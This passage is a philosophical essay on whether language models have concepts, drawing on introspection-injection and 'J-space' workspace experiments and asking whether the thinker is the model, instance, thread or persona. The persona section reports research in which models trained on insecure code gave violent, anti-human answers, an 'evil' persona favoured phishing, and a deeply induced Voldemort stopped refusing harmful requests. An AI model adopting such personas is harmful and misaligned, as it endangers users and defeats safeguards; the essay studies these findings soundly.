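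He distinguished subdoxastic states from beliefs in two ways. First, people lack access to them. Someone who believes that a bridge is orange will normally be aware of believing it if the question comes up, but the men were not aware of any information about pupils. Second, subdoxastic states are inferentially isolated. A belief can combine with almost any other belief to produce a new one, whereas a subdoxastic state leads to beliefs only by a few fixed routes.

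To illustrate isolation, Stich imagines someone who believes that if a certain rule of grammar is correct, then the linguist Noam Chomsky is seriously mistaken. If this person comes to believe that the rule is correct, they will probably conclude that Chomsky is mistaken. But if they have no opinion about the rule, they will never draw that conclusion, even though the part of their mind that processes language stores and uses the rule.

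Evans made a similar contrast in his 1981 paper on knowledge of language. He thought that a belief must be able to serve many projects. A person who believes a food is poisonous will probably avoid it, but might also hide it from a child, feed it to an enemy, or swallow a little every day to build up resistance, depending on what else they believe and want. A rat that fell ill after eating a certain food will also avoid it, but the rat's state, as Evans describes it, has only that one use, so it falls short of a belief.

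Real rats may be more flexible than the rat in this example. Its state could carry the same information about the food as the person's belief and still not be a belief, because so little else in the rat can use it.

### Three criteria that come apart

Stich and Evans between them suggest three criteria for ascribing information to a whole thinker: conscious access to it, its integration with inference and action, and the ability to report it. These criteria are usually met together. If Maria believes that her train leaves at nine, she can call this to mind, work out when to leave home, and tell Ben.

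A part can hold information that isn't available to the whole in the cases that Drayson calls implicit, where we ascribe a mental state to someone who can't put its content into words. A pianist who can play "Moon River" has a great deal of information about how to move her fingers, and it guides a skilled and deliberate action, but she can't state it. Some philosophers say that she knows, of a certain way of playing, that it is the way to play the song. Others ascribe the information to the system in her brain that controls movement. She may even be able to report it, because she could play the tune and say "this is how it goes".

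Bias is a harder case, since someone may sincerely defend anti-racist opinions but act in ways that a racist belief would best explain. By the criterion of report, this person doesn't have the racist belief, but they do if guiding behaviour is enough. The state is only partly integrated, because it affects what the person does but doesn't serve as a premise when they reason about race. A system can also report something that it doesn't reliably act on. GPT-4o, for example, could explain an ABAB rhyme scheme correctly and then fail to follow it.

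Conscious access is the most difficult criterion to apply. It can't require that the person is thinking of the information now, because most people believe that oranges aren't green without ever having considered it. The criterion is also ambiguous. In 1995 Ned Block distinguished phenomenal consciousness, which is what it is like to be in a state, from access consciousness, which is a state's availability for reasoning, action and speech. Experiments can test a network for access, but they then test much the same thing as the other two criteria.

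It may be a mistake to ask whether information is available to a thinker without saying what it is available for. The philosopher David Lewis once held three inconsistent beliefs: that Nassau Street ran roughly east–west, that the nearby railway ran roughly north–south, and that the two were roughly parallel. He explained that different fragments of his beliefs came into action in different situations. Drayson describes a proposal by Adam Elga and Agustín Rayo, which builds on this idea, that we should specify what information a person has available for various purposes. This approach suits neural networks well because an experimenter can give a network the same text many times and change only the question.

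### Asking a model about an inserted concept

In experiments first published in 2025, Anthropic tested whether models can report their internal states. Lindsey (2026) explains in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* that conversation alone can't show whether a model is describing these states or making something up. He therefore put a known state into the model and asked the model about it.

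Such experiments need a vector for each concept. In *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026), a later study using the same method, Macar, Yang and colleagues recorded a model's activation h at the end of the prompt "Tell me about oceans", for example, and subtracted the average activation m for 100 unrelated words. They then added the difference, multiplied by a strength α, to the model's activations during another conversation:

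v = h − m

new activation = old activation + αv

Researchers inserted a vector for betrayal into Claude Opus 4.1 and asked whether it detected an injected thought. According to Transformer's *Claude can identify its 'intrusive thoughts'*, the model answered that it was experiencing "something that feels like an intrusive thought", and named betrayal. Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 succeeded in about 20 per cent of trials, and less advanced models did much worse. The online critique *Introspection or entropy?* points out that the 20 per cent figure is for the best choice of layer and injection strength.

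A 20 per cent success rate would mean little if the model often claimed to detect thoughts that nobody had inserted. Macar and colleagues tested open models with 500 concepts and found a moderate detection rate with no false alarms. But a correct "yes" can still have an uninteresting cause, and researchers have since looked for several.

A model might detect an inserted concept by noticing its own words. If steering makes it mention the sea, it could infer, as a listener could, that someone has inserted the concept of oceans. *Latent Introspection* (2026) rules this out by steering the model only while it processes an earlier part of the conversation and switching the steering off before it produces any text. The study reports that models can still detect the insertion.

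Another possibility is that the insertion makes the model more inclined to say "yes" to anything. *Introspection Fine-Tuning (IFT)* (2026) tested small open models by comparing a question about an injected thought with a control question. If inserting a concept raises the model's score for "yes" relative to "no" by 3 points on both questions, for example, the net evidence of detection is 3 − 3 = 0. In the experiments, the two shifts matched almost exactly across conditions, with a correlation of 0.999. Much larger models such as Claude Opus 4 may not have this problem, according to the study.

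*A mechanistic study of language model introspection* (2026) avoids the difficulty with a test that has no yes-or-no answer. Researchers inserted a concept at one of ten tokens and asked the model which one. All three models tested did better than the 10 per cent expected from guessing. When the researchers instead replaced a token with the concept's name, without inserting anything, the models rarely picked it out, so they weren't just looking for an odd word. However, the researchers used only the 300 concepts that worked best in preliminary trials, so accuracy would probably be lower for concepts chosen at random.

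These results are strong evidence that some models can report a disturbance in their activations, but it is less clear whether they can report what the disturbance represents. Lederman and Mahowald (2026), in *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, repeated Lindsey's experiment extensively on large open models. The models could often tell that something unusual had happened even when they couldn't reliably identify the concept. They tended to guess common, concrete things such as an apple, and their wrong guesses came earlier in their answers than their right ones.

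Someone who walks into a room may sense that something has moved without knowing what. Similarly, if researchers insert the concept of a bridge and the model reports an apple, the model can report that there is a disturbance but not that it concerns bridges. The trials in which Claude named the right concept are better evidence that information about the concept is available for report, though they concern a state that researchers imposed on the model. A model that can't report such a state might still be able to report the states it forms itself.

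### A workspace in language models

In July 2026 Anthropic published *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, a study by Gurnee and colleagues of the states that a model forms for itself. Global workspace theory, an account of consciousness in the brain, inspired the study. According to this theory, many specialised processes run in parallel outside our awareness, and information becomes consciously accessible when it enters a shared workspace that many of these processes can read. Gurnee and colleagues looked for something with a similar function in Claude models, mainly Claude Sonnet 4.5. They took no position on whether the models have experiences.

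They began with report. For each layer they calculated how a very small change to an activation h at one token t would change the final layer's activations at that token and later ones, and averaged the result over 1,000 texts:

J = average of ∂h(final layer, t′) / ∂h(this layer, t), for t′ at or after t

Multiplying J by the matrix that converts the model's final activations into token scores gives one direction for each token in the model's vocabulary. Moving an activation along the direction for "spider" makes the model more likely, on average, to output "spider" now or later. The researchers used an average because an activation might promote a word in one text for reasons specific to that text, and they were looking for representations that the model is poised to put into words in general.

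At any point, only about 25 of these directions are meaningfully active. Gurnee and colleagues call the activations that can be built from a small number of them the "J-space". The J-space never accounted for more than 10 per cent of the variance in the model's activations.

The researchers defined the directions by their effect on words, so it isn't surprising that the directions affect what the model reports. When the model had thought of soccer and the researchers exchanged the directions for "soccer" and "rugby", it reported rugby instead. A more demanding experiment split ordinary concept vectors, like those in the insertion studies, into a part inside the J-space and a part outside it. The inside part contained only 6 or 7 per cent of the vector's variance. Exchanging the inside parts of two concepts at a fixed strength put the new concept among the model's five most likely answers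 in 59 per cent of trials, while exchanging the outside parts at the same strength did so in only 5 per cent. Most of the representation of soccer that a researcher would find in the model therefore contributes almost nothing to the model's ability to report that it is thinking of soccer.

More surprisingly, the same directions also matter for inference. Given "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", the model activates the direction for "spider", a word that appears in neither the question nor the answer. When the researchers swapped the "spider" direction for the "ant" direction, the answer changed from 8 to 6. Across 50 questions that needed an unstated intermediate step, such swaps produced the answer that fits the new concept 70 per cent of the time in Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5, and 54 per cent of the time in the smaller Haiku 4.5.

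Gurnee and colleagues also in effect tested Evans's idea that a belief serves many projects. They had the model complete sentences about France's capital, language and continent, and each time made the same swap between the direction for France and the direction for China. The model gave the answers for China. With other countries, and with months, animals and numbers, the swap worked in 76 of 192 trials (about 40 per cent), and in 101 when they doubled its strength. It worked best for countries and worst for numbers. So one internal state can serve several purposes, at least for some concepts, though completing sentences about a country involves a much narrower range of purposes than Evans had in mind for the poison.

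### The same information, used in two ways

The experiment closest to the contrast between the rat and the person used eight short passages, each in a language that the text never names. The researchers gave the model a passage with different tasks, and exchanged the direction for its language with the direction for another. For a Spanish passage, with "Spanish" exchanged for "French", the results were:

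| Task | Without the exchange | With the exchange |
|---|---|---|
| Name the language | Spanish | French |
| Name a famous author in it | Gabriel García Márquez | Victor Hugo |
| Name the currency before the euro | Peseta | Franc |
| Continue the passage | Fluent Spanish | Fluent Spanish |
| Say whether the passage switches language (it does) | Yes | Yes |

Across the eight passages, the model's answers to questions about the language changed on almost every trial, but its ability to continue the passage and to notice a sentence in another language was largely unaffected. The model must have information about the language to continue in Spanish, but its ability to do so doesn't depend on the state the researchers altered. That ability resembles the rat's avoidance of the food, while the state behind the model's answers about authors and currencies is more like the person's belief.

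A second experiment concerned line length. Language models keep count of the characters in a line because the count helps them predict where the line will break. When the model continued one of eleven passages, it broke its lines in about the right place, but no numbers appeared in the J-space. When the researchers asked how long a line was, numbers appeared and the model answered "46". Numbers appeared even more often when the model had to give the first letter of the number, and it correctly answered "F". Replacing counts in the forties with counts in the sixties changed these answers to "65" and "S" but had no effect on where the model broke its lines.

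So the count can guide behaviour without being in a form the model can report, like the pianist's knowledge of how to move her fingers. Unlike the pianist, the model can convert it into that form when a question requires it. Calling the count simply available or unavailable to the model would therefore be misleading.

Gurnee and colleagues found that only a small fraction of autoencoder features line up with the J-space, and that the rest mostly concern grammar and low-level bookkeeping. A feature for line length can be genuine, and ablating it can change the output, but neither fact would show that the model can think about line length. Researchers could check whether a feature for the Golden Gate Bridge lines up with the J-space, but the check would need care because the method finds directions for single tokens and the bridge's name has several. The phrase "prompt injection", for example,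 shows up as two separate words.

### Information that a probe can find

Much of the evidence about what networks represent comes from probes. As Gurnee and colleagues note, a probe may recover information that the model never uses. Suppose that in a layer with three neurons, the middle neuron always outputs 1 when a text is in Spanish and 0 otherwise. A probe could use that output to identify Spanish texts perfectly. But if every later layer multiplies the output by zero, it can't affect anything the model does.

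Information can also fail to reach an answer for other reasons. When Llama-3.1-8B named the wrong month, it had often found the right total but failed at a later step. In the Spanish experiment, "Spanish" was as prominent in the J-space when the model was continuing the passage as when it was naming the language. Continuing the passage didn't require that information, just as Maria doesn't need her train's departure time while she is cooking.

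Researchers therefore can't show that information is unavailable merely by decoding it and finding that one answer doesn't depend on it. They have to try other questions. Gurnee and colleagues describe a study that comes nearer to showing unavailability. In it, Bogdan and Lindsey found that a model can represent the same fact about a person in two formats, one for whoever the text is discussing now and another for someone it discussed earlier. The model can use only the first format to answer explicit questions about that fact. A probe trained on the second format could therefore decode a person's name or character trait that the model couldn't state from that representation.

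Information held by a part of the network but unavailable to the whole would fit Stich's description of a subdoxastic state fairly well, provided that it still contributed to what the model writes. Information that affects nothing wouldn't be subdoxastic. Blindsight is a different case, because the visual information that patients can't report does affect their guesses.

### How far the workspace evidence goes

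Anthropic invited outside researchers to respond to the study and published their replies together as *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues, 2026). The commentators mostly accept that the study found something important but disagree about what it found.

Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind repeated some of the experiments on an open model, Qwen 3.6 27B. He found a weak but positive effect on verbal reports and reproduced a result about the use of English representations in other languages. He could not reproduce the poetry and arithmetic results, and thought this might be because he had made mistakes or because the model was weaker. The result for questions with an unstated intermediate step was ambiguous. Swapping the final answer always worked at least as well as swapping the intermediate step, so swapping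 countries, for example, may have worked only because the direction for France resembles the direction for Paris. In Claude, swapping the intermediate step took effect at earlier layers than swapping the answer, which counts against that explanation. Nanda was persuaded that models have a kind of working memory, but considered the J-space only an approximation of it.

Patrick Butlin and three co-authors raise a different doubt. They agree that certain representations in these models are accessible for reasoning and report, but question whether these form a single "stream". Some might be accessible through a mechanism useful for arithmetic and others through one useful for stories, with little influence on each other. To show that there is a single stream, researchers would need better evidence of shared mechanisms that control what enters it and what it affects. A workspace in the full sense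 of the theory would also have to connect specialised modules, which the Anthropic team didn't claim to find.

This would matter to Evans because it bears on the generality constraint. If unconnected mechanisms gave access to a model's ideas about bridges and its ideas about prices, the model might answer questions about both and still be unable to think that a bridge is expensive. The exchanges of countries and animals suggest that many of the model's processes can read a common format, but they don't test whether any accessible representation can combine with any other. The directions also show only which concepts are active, so a list containing "spider", "ant" and "larger" doesn't distinguish the thought that the spider is larger from the thought that the ant is.

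Removing the whole J-space gives some further evidence that its contents belong together. When the researchers suppressed the ten strongest directions at each token over a wide range of layers, accuracy on questions with an unstated step fell almost to zero. The model could still judge whether a review was favourable, answer multiple-choice questions and find an answer in a passage. It also did much better on mathematics problems when it could write out its working. We would expect this if the J-space holds intermediate results for many kinds of reasoning, since the model could write those results down instead.

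### Whether availability is only a fact about parts

Hornsby and McDowell could accept all of this and still object that it concerns only parts. If an activation in a middle layer affects many later components, that is a relation between components, none of which has the concept of Spanish. It is hard to see how sending a vector to more components could amount to the model's having the concept. On McDowell's view, the workspace would at most help enable the model to think.

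Functionalists reply that a fact about a whole often consists in relations between its parts. An orchestra is in tune when its instruments agree in pitch, and nothing further has to happen. Dennett made the same point about consciousness by comparing it to fame. People become famous when enough others know about them, and they don't also have to appear before a special audience. Similarly, he thought a representation becomes conscious by gaining enough influence in the brain, without also having to be shown to an inner self. Dehaene and Naccache apply his phrase "fame in the brain" to the representations in Claude's J-space.

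Fame, or wide influence within a system, can't be quite enough to make information available to the whole. When a person is under stress, the hormone cortisol carries a signal to almost every organ in her body, but this doesn't give her any information about her adrenal glands. It also matters which processes receive the signal. Block's definition of access consciousness requires that a state be "broadcast for free use in reasoning" and for the rational control of action. Neil Levy, whom Butlin and colleagues quote, writes of making information available to "the processing systems constitutive of the agent". Evans set a similar condition for a person's having information, so he would have considered a state's connections relevant to whose information it is, even though he reserved concepts for the whole person.

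The critic can answer that these conditions still rely on the personal level, because we know which processes matter only if we already know what it is for someone to reason, judge or answer a question. That seems true, and Gurnee and colleagues worked this way. They chose tasks such as naming an author, then looked for the states on which the answers depended. But even if we have to understand reasoning before we can look for its mechanism, the mechanism may still be relevant to whether a given system reasons. Similarly, a doctor has to know what seeing is before looking for the damage that has made a patient blind, but the damage is still relevant to whether the patient can see.

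Drayson traces much of the remaining disagreement to method. Philosophers who give priority to the personal level tend to trust reflection and conceptual analysis more than science to tell them what the mind is. Those who give priority to the subpersonal level distrust intuition and would revise our ordinary descriptions of people if they conflicted with the best psychology. More experiments on Claude won't settle that dispute. They can show which of its answers depend on a piece of information, but we also have to know what the agent is before we can say the information is available to it, and that is much harder to know for a language model than for Maria, where it is fairly easy.

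## Which whole has the concept: model, conversation or character

The objection to calling features concepts and the replies to it both assume that there is a whole thinker. It is obvious which whole that is in Maria's case, but not in Claude's, even though someone who asks Claude about the Golden Gate Bridge seems to be talking to one thing. The answer is computed from weights that thousands of other conversations are using at the same moment. The machines doing the computing may change from one reply to the next, and the voice is that of a character Anthropic trained the model to play.

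### Weights, machines, instances and threads

The simplest candidate is the model, meaning the network's design together with its weights, the numbers that training fixed. *Where is the Mind?* (Beckmann and Butlin, 2026) reports three reasons why the philosopher David Chalmers rejects it. A model in this sense is an abstract object, like a recipe, and could exist even if no computer ever ran it. It doesn't change during a conversation, so it can't learn anything from one. It also behaves so differently in different conversations that no single character fits it. Simon Goldstein and Harvey Lederman agree that we can't predict what a model will do by ascribing one set of beliefs and desires to it.

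That last reason counts less against concepts than against beliefs. A model that plays a geographer in one conversation and a flat-earther in another contradicts itself about the shape of the Earth, but it has to represent the Earth in both. The point about change is more serious. Suppose Ana tells Claude about the Tarn Bridge, a footbridge that her village opened last week. Claude can then judge that the bridge is shorter than the Golden Gate Bridge and infer that cars can't use it. In a separate conversation with Ben, Claude can do neither, though the weights are the same. So the weights didn't acquire a concept of the Tarn Bridge, even if something else did.

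A physical machine running the model is at least concrete, but Jonathan Birch points out that ten different data centres might produce the ten replies in one conversation, and a single machine usually works on many conversations at once. Shiller (2025), in *How many digital minds can dance on the streaming multiprocessors*, asks what would follow if such interwoven computations gave rise to consciousness. He finds it coherent both that one cluster of processors could host many minds and that it could host at most one, and he sees no clear way to choose. It is also awkward to attribute the concept of the Tarn Bridge to a machine that might be working for Ana and Ben at the same time.

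Many philosophers therefore prefer the virtual instance, which is the model as it runs in one conversation, whatever hardware it runs on. *Are LLMs persisting interlocutors* recounts Chalmers's comparison with an Amazon shopping cart. Hardware in several parts of the world implements the cart, but the shopper has one virtual cart with definite contents, and it is real enough for the shopper to care what is in it.

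Sometimes, however, a company's software switches models partway through a conversation, for instance to send a hard question to a model that reasons for longer. The virtual instance then ends, though the user may not notice. Chalmers wants us to be talking to the same thing throughout the conversation, so he identifies that thing with a thread, a series of virtual instances in which each takes over the conversation from the one before. In the abstract of his talk *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*, he calls such things "quasi-agents" with "quasi-beliefs". The prefix lets him describe how they behave without settling whether they have minds.

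Birch thinks nothing lasts through the conversation. Each step is a separate event, connected to the next only by the transcript, much as a patient's notes connect one doctor to her successor, so he thinks the user's sense of a persisting partner is an illusion. Keeling and Street (2026), in *Chuck, Wilson and the emergence of artificial minds in human-AI conversations*, reply that the comparison fails when the same model runs throughout. They think two runs of one model are more like a doctor and an exact duplicate of her, with the same memories and dispositions, and the duplicate might well continue the first doctor's mental life. They concede that this reply doesn't help when different models run at different steps.

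### What attention carries forward

Beckmann and Butlin's answer differs from Birch's and is based on how a language model uses what it has already processed. At each layer, the attention heads compute two vectors for every token, a key and a value, and the model stores both. The key works like an index entry, and the value holds the information itself. When the model processes a later token, each head computes a third vector, the query, and compares it with the stored keys. The head then adds up the stored values, giving more weight to those whose keys match the query more closely. If the weights for three earlier tokens are 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, the head passes on the sum of 0.7 of the first value, 0.2 of the second and 0.1 of the third.

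Beckmann and Butlin call these links across the conversation attention streams. In Llama 3 70B, which has 80 layers and stores keys and values for 8 heads in each, the 101st token can draw on 100 earlier positions:

8 heads × 80 layers × 100 positions = 64,000 streams

Each stream carries 128 numbers, so the model can use about 8.2 million numbers when it predicts the next token. The directions that serve as features within a layer also organise the numbers in the streams. The model can therefore pass a feature for "Michael Jordan" from the name to a later word, where it helps the model predict "basketball".

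The figure of 64,000 is less impressive than it looks, because it counts channels, many of which may carry almost nothing on a given occasion, and would be the same for a hundred tokens of gibberish. What the streams carry matters more. Beckmann and Butlin cite an experiment in which Claude had to write a line rhyming with "He saw a carrot and had to grab it". A feature for "rabbit" became active before the model began the line, and it then wrote "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". On their account, attention carried the feature forward and steered each word towards the rhyme, much as an intention would.

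Birch could answer that anyone with the transcript and the weights could recompute the stored keys and values. When a conversation moves to another machine, that machine usually does recompute them by processing the whole transcript again. Beckmann and Butlin accept this, and allow that we could count either one interrupted instance or several successive ones. Their argument still shows that more than a transcript connects one word to the next while the model is writing a reply. It is weaker for two replies from different machines, because that connection runs through the transcript, although the same weights turn the transcript back into nearly the same internal states.

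Beckmann and Butlin think the connection breaks when the model itself changes. The new model can't use the old one's keys and values, because they depend on weights it doesn't have. If the switch came after "His hunger", the new model might finish the line with "grew into a lifelong habit". Beckmann and Butlin conclude that such a conversation hosts two minds in succession, so they favour the virtual instance over the thread.

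They say that this conclusion assumes representationalism, and the assumption matters for concepts. If having a concept of the bridge means having an internal symbol for it, switching models replaces every symbol at once. If it means having an ability, the thread may keep the ability throughout, since both models can judge that the bridge is orange, even if they do so by different internal means.

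### Personas

A different character can also seem to take over a conversation while the model stays the same. Researchers study this with persona vectors, which are directions in activation space for character traits. *This Is So Claude!* (Loi, 2026) describes how Chen and colleagues derived them in 2025. They got a model to show a trait such as sycophancy and then its opposite, and took the difference in activations as the direction for the trait. High activation along the sycophancy direction helps predict that the model is about to flatter someone, and steering against it makes flattery less likely.

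Some of these directions affect almost everything a model does. In one experiment, researchers trained GPT-4o on 6,000 examples of insecure computer code. The model then gave violent and anti-human answers to questions unrelated to code. Models trained on secure code did not give such answers. In another experiment, a model had learned to answer a coding question with a command that deletes files. It then named Hitler as someone it would invite to dinner, which the coding examples can't have taught it. Beckmann and Butlin infer that training moved the model along an "evil" direction and so made available patterns of inference that its weights already contained.

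Lu and colleagues (2026) had three models play 275 roles and averaged the activations for each role. Four dimensions accounted for 70 per cent of the variation among the roles in Gemma 2 27B, while it took 19 in Llama 3.3 70B. The main dimension ran from roles such as teacher and librarian, which resemble the usual helpful assistant, to roles such as ghost and demon. When a user kept asking one model about its own experience, it drifted away from the assistant end of this dimension and began to claim that it was conscious. Chalmers has named this recurring character Aura. Aura disappeared when the researchers kept the activations from drifting too far.

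Beckmann and Butlin then tested how Aura persists from one reply to the next. In a conversation where the character had already appeared, they altered only the keys and values stored for the model's own earlier words, by about 15 per cent in the assistant's direction. When asked ten times who it was, the unaltered model always answered that it was a "ghost in the machine", while the altered one always answered that it was a language model. So a persona seems to last partly because the model attends to its own past states.

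These findings lead them to two further candidates. On the instance-persona view, a mind is the part of a virtual instance during which one persona is active. On the model-persona view, a mind is the set of mechanisms in a model that produce a persona's behaviour in any conversation where that persona appears.

Model, conversation and character divide the same exchanges differently. Suppose Ana talks to a large model that switches halfway through from playing the assistant to playing a character called Aura. Ben talks to the assistant the whole time, but halfway through, the company switches him from the large model to a small one. Each half of each conversation runs on a different machine.

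| Candidate | Thinkers in the example | Number |
|---|---|---|
| Model | Large; small | 2 |
| Physical machine | One for each half of each conversation | 4 |
| Virtual instance | Large with Ana; large with Ben; small with Ben | 3 |
| Thread | Ana's conversation; Ben's conversation | 2 |
| Instance-persona | Assistant with Ana; Aura with Ana; large assistant with Ben; small assistant with Ben | 4 |
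| Model-persona | Large assistant; large Aura; small assistant | 3 |

One argument for the persona views is that the assistant and Aura each have fairly coherent values, while Ana's conversation as a whole does not. But people survive great changes of character. After an iron rod went through the head of Phineas Gage, a railway worker, his friends said he was "no longer Gage", yet hardly anyone concludes that he died and another man took his place. Gage kept his memories, and Aura likewise has access to everything the assistant stored earlier in the conversation.

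Another difficulty for the model-persona view is that nothing said to Aura in one conversation reaches Aura in another. Two users could tell her incompatible things, and a single mind would then believe both. Beckmann and Butlin compare this to a person who believes different things at different times. They also describe a user who loses an account, gets the same model to produce Aura again, and feels that he has recovered a friend. The view depends on personas having definite boundaries, and Beckmann and Butlin consider the evidence for that preliminary.

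Loi points out that fans of the guitarist David Gilmour can recognise his style in a solo they have never heard, but the style isn't an individual, and other guitarists can imitate it. Similarly, a persona vector may help to explain why a reply sounds like Claude without showing where one mind stops and another starts. Beckmann and Butlin accept that one could treat personas as personalities that a single mind can take on or lose, but they don't think the evidence requires this.

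### A model's concepts and a persona's beliefs

Perhaps different wholes have different mental states. Goldstein and Levinstein suggest that questions about representation primarily concern the language model, while questions about dispositions to act concern the chatbot built on it. They also allow that a system could represent the world but behave too haphazardly to have beliefs and desires. One might then say that the model has the concepts and each persona has its own beliefs.

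Beckmann and Butlin hypothesise that personas draw on a common stock of features even if they disagree about what is good and what is true. Some evidence fits their hypothesis. They report that Gilg and colleagues (2026) found a direction that measures how much a model favours a task. In the assistant, it is strongly active for creative writing and only weakly active for writing a phishing email, a message designed to trick people into giving away passwords. In the evil persona, it is strongly active for phishing. The two personas can differ over phishing only if both represent it in some way. Lampinen and colleagues (2026) found that a direction for whether a claim is true also depends on the persona.

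A character who lacks a concept that the model represents would be a harder test. Keeling and Street imagine a game of Dungeons & Dragons in which Callum plays Cadenza the Bard. They note that Cadenza would break the pretence by talking about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow. Now suppose that a language model plays Cadenza and a user asks about the equations. Cadenza replies that he has never heard of them, but a feature for the equations was active while the model read the question.

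If Cadenza is a thinker, he lacks the concept, because he can't judge or infer anything about the equations. The feature may help produce his ignorance, since the model has to recognise the topic to predict that a bard wouldn't recognise it. So the feature would influence what Cadenza says without being the vehicle of any concept he has. This seems to support the split, on which the model has the concept and Cadenza lacks it.

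But Keeling and Street's own discussion of the game suggests a simpler description. They deny that the human players' characters have minds, because attributing minds to the players predicts everything that attributing minds to the characters would, and also predicts what happens when someone steps out of the game. The same reasoning applies to a model that would explain the equations as soon as the user dropped the pretence. The assistant has the concept but does not reveal it while playing the role, just as Callum would not. Beckmann and Butlin cite evidence that some roles are this shallow. An assistant playing Voldemort still refuses harmful requests, whereas a model in which researchers have induced Voldemort more deeply does not.

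Suppose researchers induced Cadenza so deeply that nothing a user said could bring the assistant back. They could ask him how water will swirl behind a mill wheel, without naming the equations, and test whether ablating the feature made his answers worse. If it did, the information would be guiding what he says even though he can't talk about it. If ablation made no difference to this or anything else he did, Cadenza would be unable to use the concept, though the weights would still contain what another persona needs to have it.

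Even then, it would be misleading to say that the model has the concept. If concepts are abilities, as Evans held, and only personas judge and infer, then only personas can exercise them. The model provides what a persona needs to exercise the concept, much as a house's telephone wiring lets a tenant make calls once she plugs in a telephone. On this view, personas share the vehicle or the core realizer of a concept, but the concept itself belongs to whatever has the beliefs.

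### If there is no thinker

Perhaps neither the model, the conversation nor the character has the concept. Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025) argue in *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless* that a model's words could have literal meaning only if the model had certain intentions, which it can't plausibly have. Someone could accept this and still credit the model with thoughts that its words fail to express. But a sceptic who also denied that the model has beliefs would leave no thinker to have the concept of the bridge. Features would then realize nothing at the personal level, though they could still carry information and explain why the model produces one word and not another, as states in a calculator explain what appears on its display.

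If there is no thinker, the network has no concepts, and studying the whole model's behaviour would be no better a way to look for them than studying its features. The absence of a thinker would therefore support the case against feature research less than it seems to.

Interpretationists reply that being a thinker requires much less. Lederman and Mahowald's *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?* (2024) first defends the idea that a model's text borrows its meaning from the human texts it learned from, as a photocopy does. This is hard to maintain when a model makes up a new name for a new thing, since no earlier author used the name. An intention to refer to the thing would easily explain the name's meaning, and interpretationists can ascribe that intention to the model for this reason alone, without looking for a corresponding internal state.

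Keeling and Street apply this approach to chatbot characters. A character replies to its users, so two users with different theories about it can find out who is wrong. Wilson, the volleyball that a castaway befriends in the film *Cast Away*, is their contrasting case. Two castaways could ascribe quite different thoughts to Wilson, and nothing the ball did would correct either of them. Keeling and Street doubt that the underlying model also has a mind. Outside conversations, it behaves much as it did before its training as an assistant, and it produces output such as formatted data, which we could not predict any better by ascribing beliefs or desires to it.

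Keeling and Street's case is conditional on interpretationism, which they don't argue for, and it faces the problem that Block's lookup table raises for interpretationism. They hold that a character exists in the conversation between user and model, and so can survive a change of model. If they are right, a character's concept of the Golden Gate Bridge might depend on one model's features in the morning and another's in the afternoon, and researchers who studied only one of those models would find only one of the concept's realizers.

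### Scattered parts and several wholes

The opposite danger is to assemble a thinker out of pieces. Khadangi (2026), in *We Built a Mirror and Mistook It for a Mind*, describes an error that he calls the "Mereological Quantifier Shift". His subject is consciousness, for which some researchers have drawn up lists of indicators. In a system built from several programs, a database might supply the memory, one call to a model the planning, and a separate critic the self-assessment. A user who sees all of this under one name may conclude that one thing has every indicator. If Mᵢ(x) means that x meets condition i, the mistake is to infer

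∃x ∀i Mᵢ(x) from ∀i ∃x Mᵢ(x)

Every child in a class has a mother, but it doesn't follow that one woman is the mother of them all.

The same mistake is possible with concepts. An image classifier might recognise the Golden Gate Bridge, a database might store its length, and a language model might draw conclusions about bridges in general. Between them, the three programs meet every condition for having the concept, but perhaps no one thing meets them all. We can't fix this just by counting the programs as one system because, as Khadangi observes, a wide enough boundary will include almost any set of properties we like.

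The conclusion may still be true even though the argument is invalid. Different regions of Maria's brain help her to recognise a bridge, remember its name and work out whether a lorry will fit under it. She still has one concept of the bridge because each region can use what the others supply. Researchers can look for similar connections in an artificial system by changing what one part represents and checking whether the other parts change accordingly. When Anthropic's researchers swapped Claude's internal representation of "Spanish" for that of "French", its answers about authors and currencies changed together. If someone changed the bridge's length in the database and the language model kept reasoning from the old length, that would be a reason to doubt that the three programs form one thinker.

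Khadangi proposes the stricter condition that a subject of experience must be a physically continuous process that inherits the effects of its own choices, and that no copy can inherit them in its place. Even if this is true of subjects of experience, the generality constraint does not require it of a thinker with concepts.

It may also be a mistake to look for just one whole. Jones and colleagues (2026), whom Beckmann and Butlin cite, argue that we can count language models at different levels in different contexts. Loi describes a study by Douglas and colleagues (2026) that distinguishes six ways of drawing the boundary of an AI self, including the weights, the instance, the character, and the model together with its tools and surroundings. The researchers investigated whether models can adopt these boundaries and whether doing so changes their behavior, but a model's willingness to describe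 itself in one of these ways doesn't make the description true.

Having several thinkers is less of a problem for attributing concepts than for assigning blame. In an ordinary conversation with one model and one persona, the virtual instance, the thread and the persona all produce the same judgements about the Golden Gate Bridge, so evidence that one of them has the concept is evidence that the others do too. They differ in special cases, such as a bridge that only Ana has mentioned, a switch of models, or a bard who has never heard of fluid dynamics. In these cases, a claim about "the model's concepts" has no clear meaning until someone says which whole it is about.

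The activations behind a dictionary of features come from many texts, in which the model may be continuing the words of all sorts of people. Its features are therefore candidates for what some persona could think with. To find out which of them the assistant thinks with, researchers would have to run their ablations and swaps while the assistant is talking.
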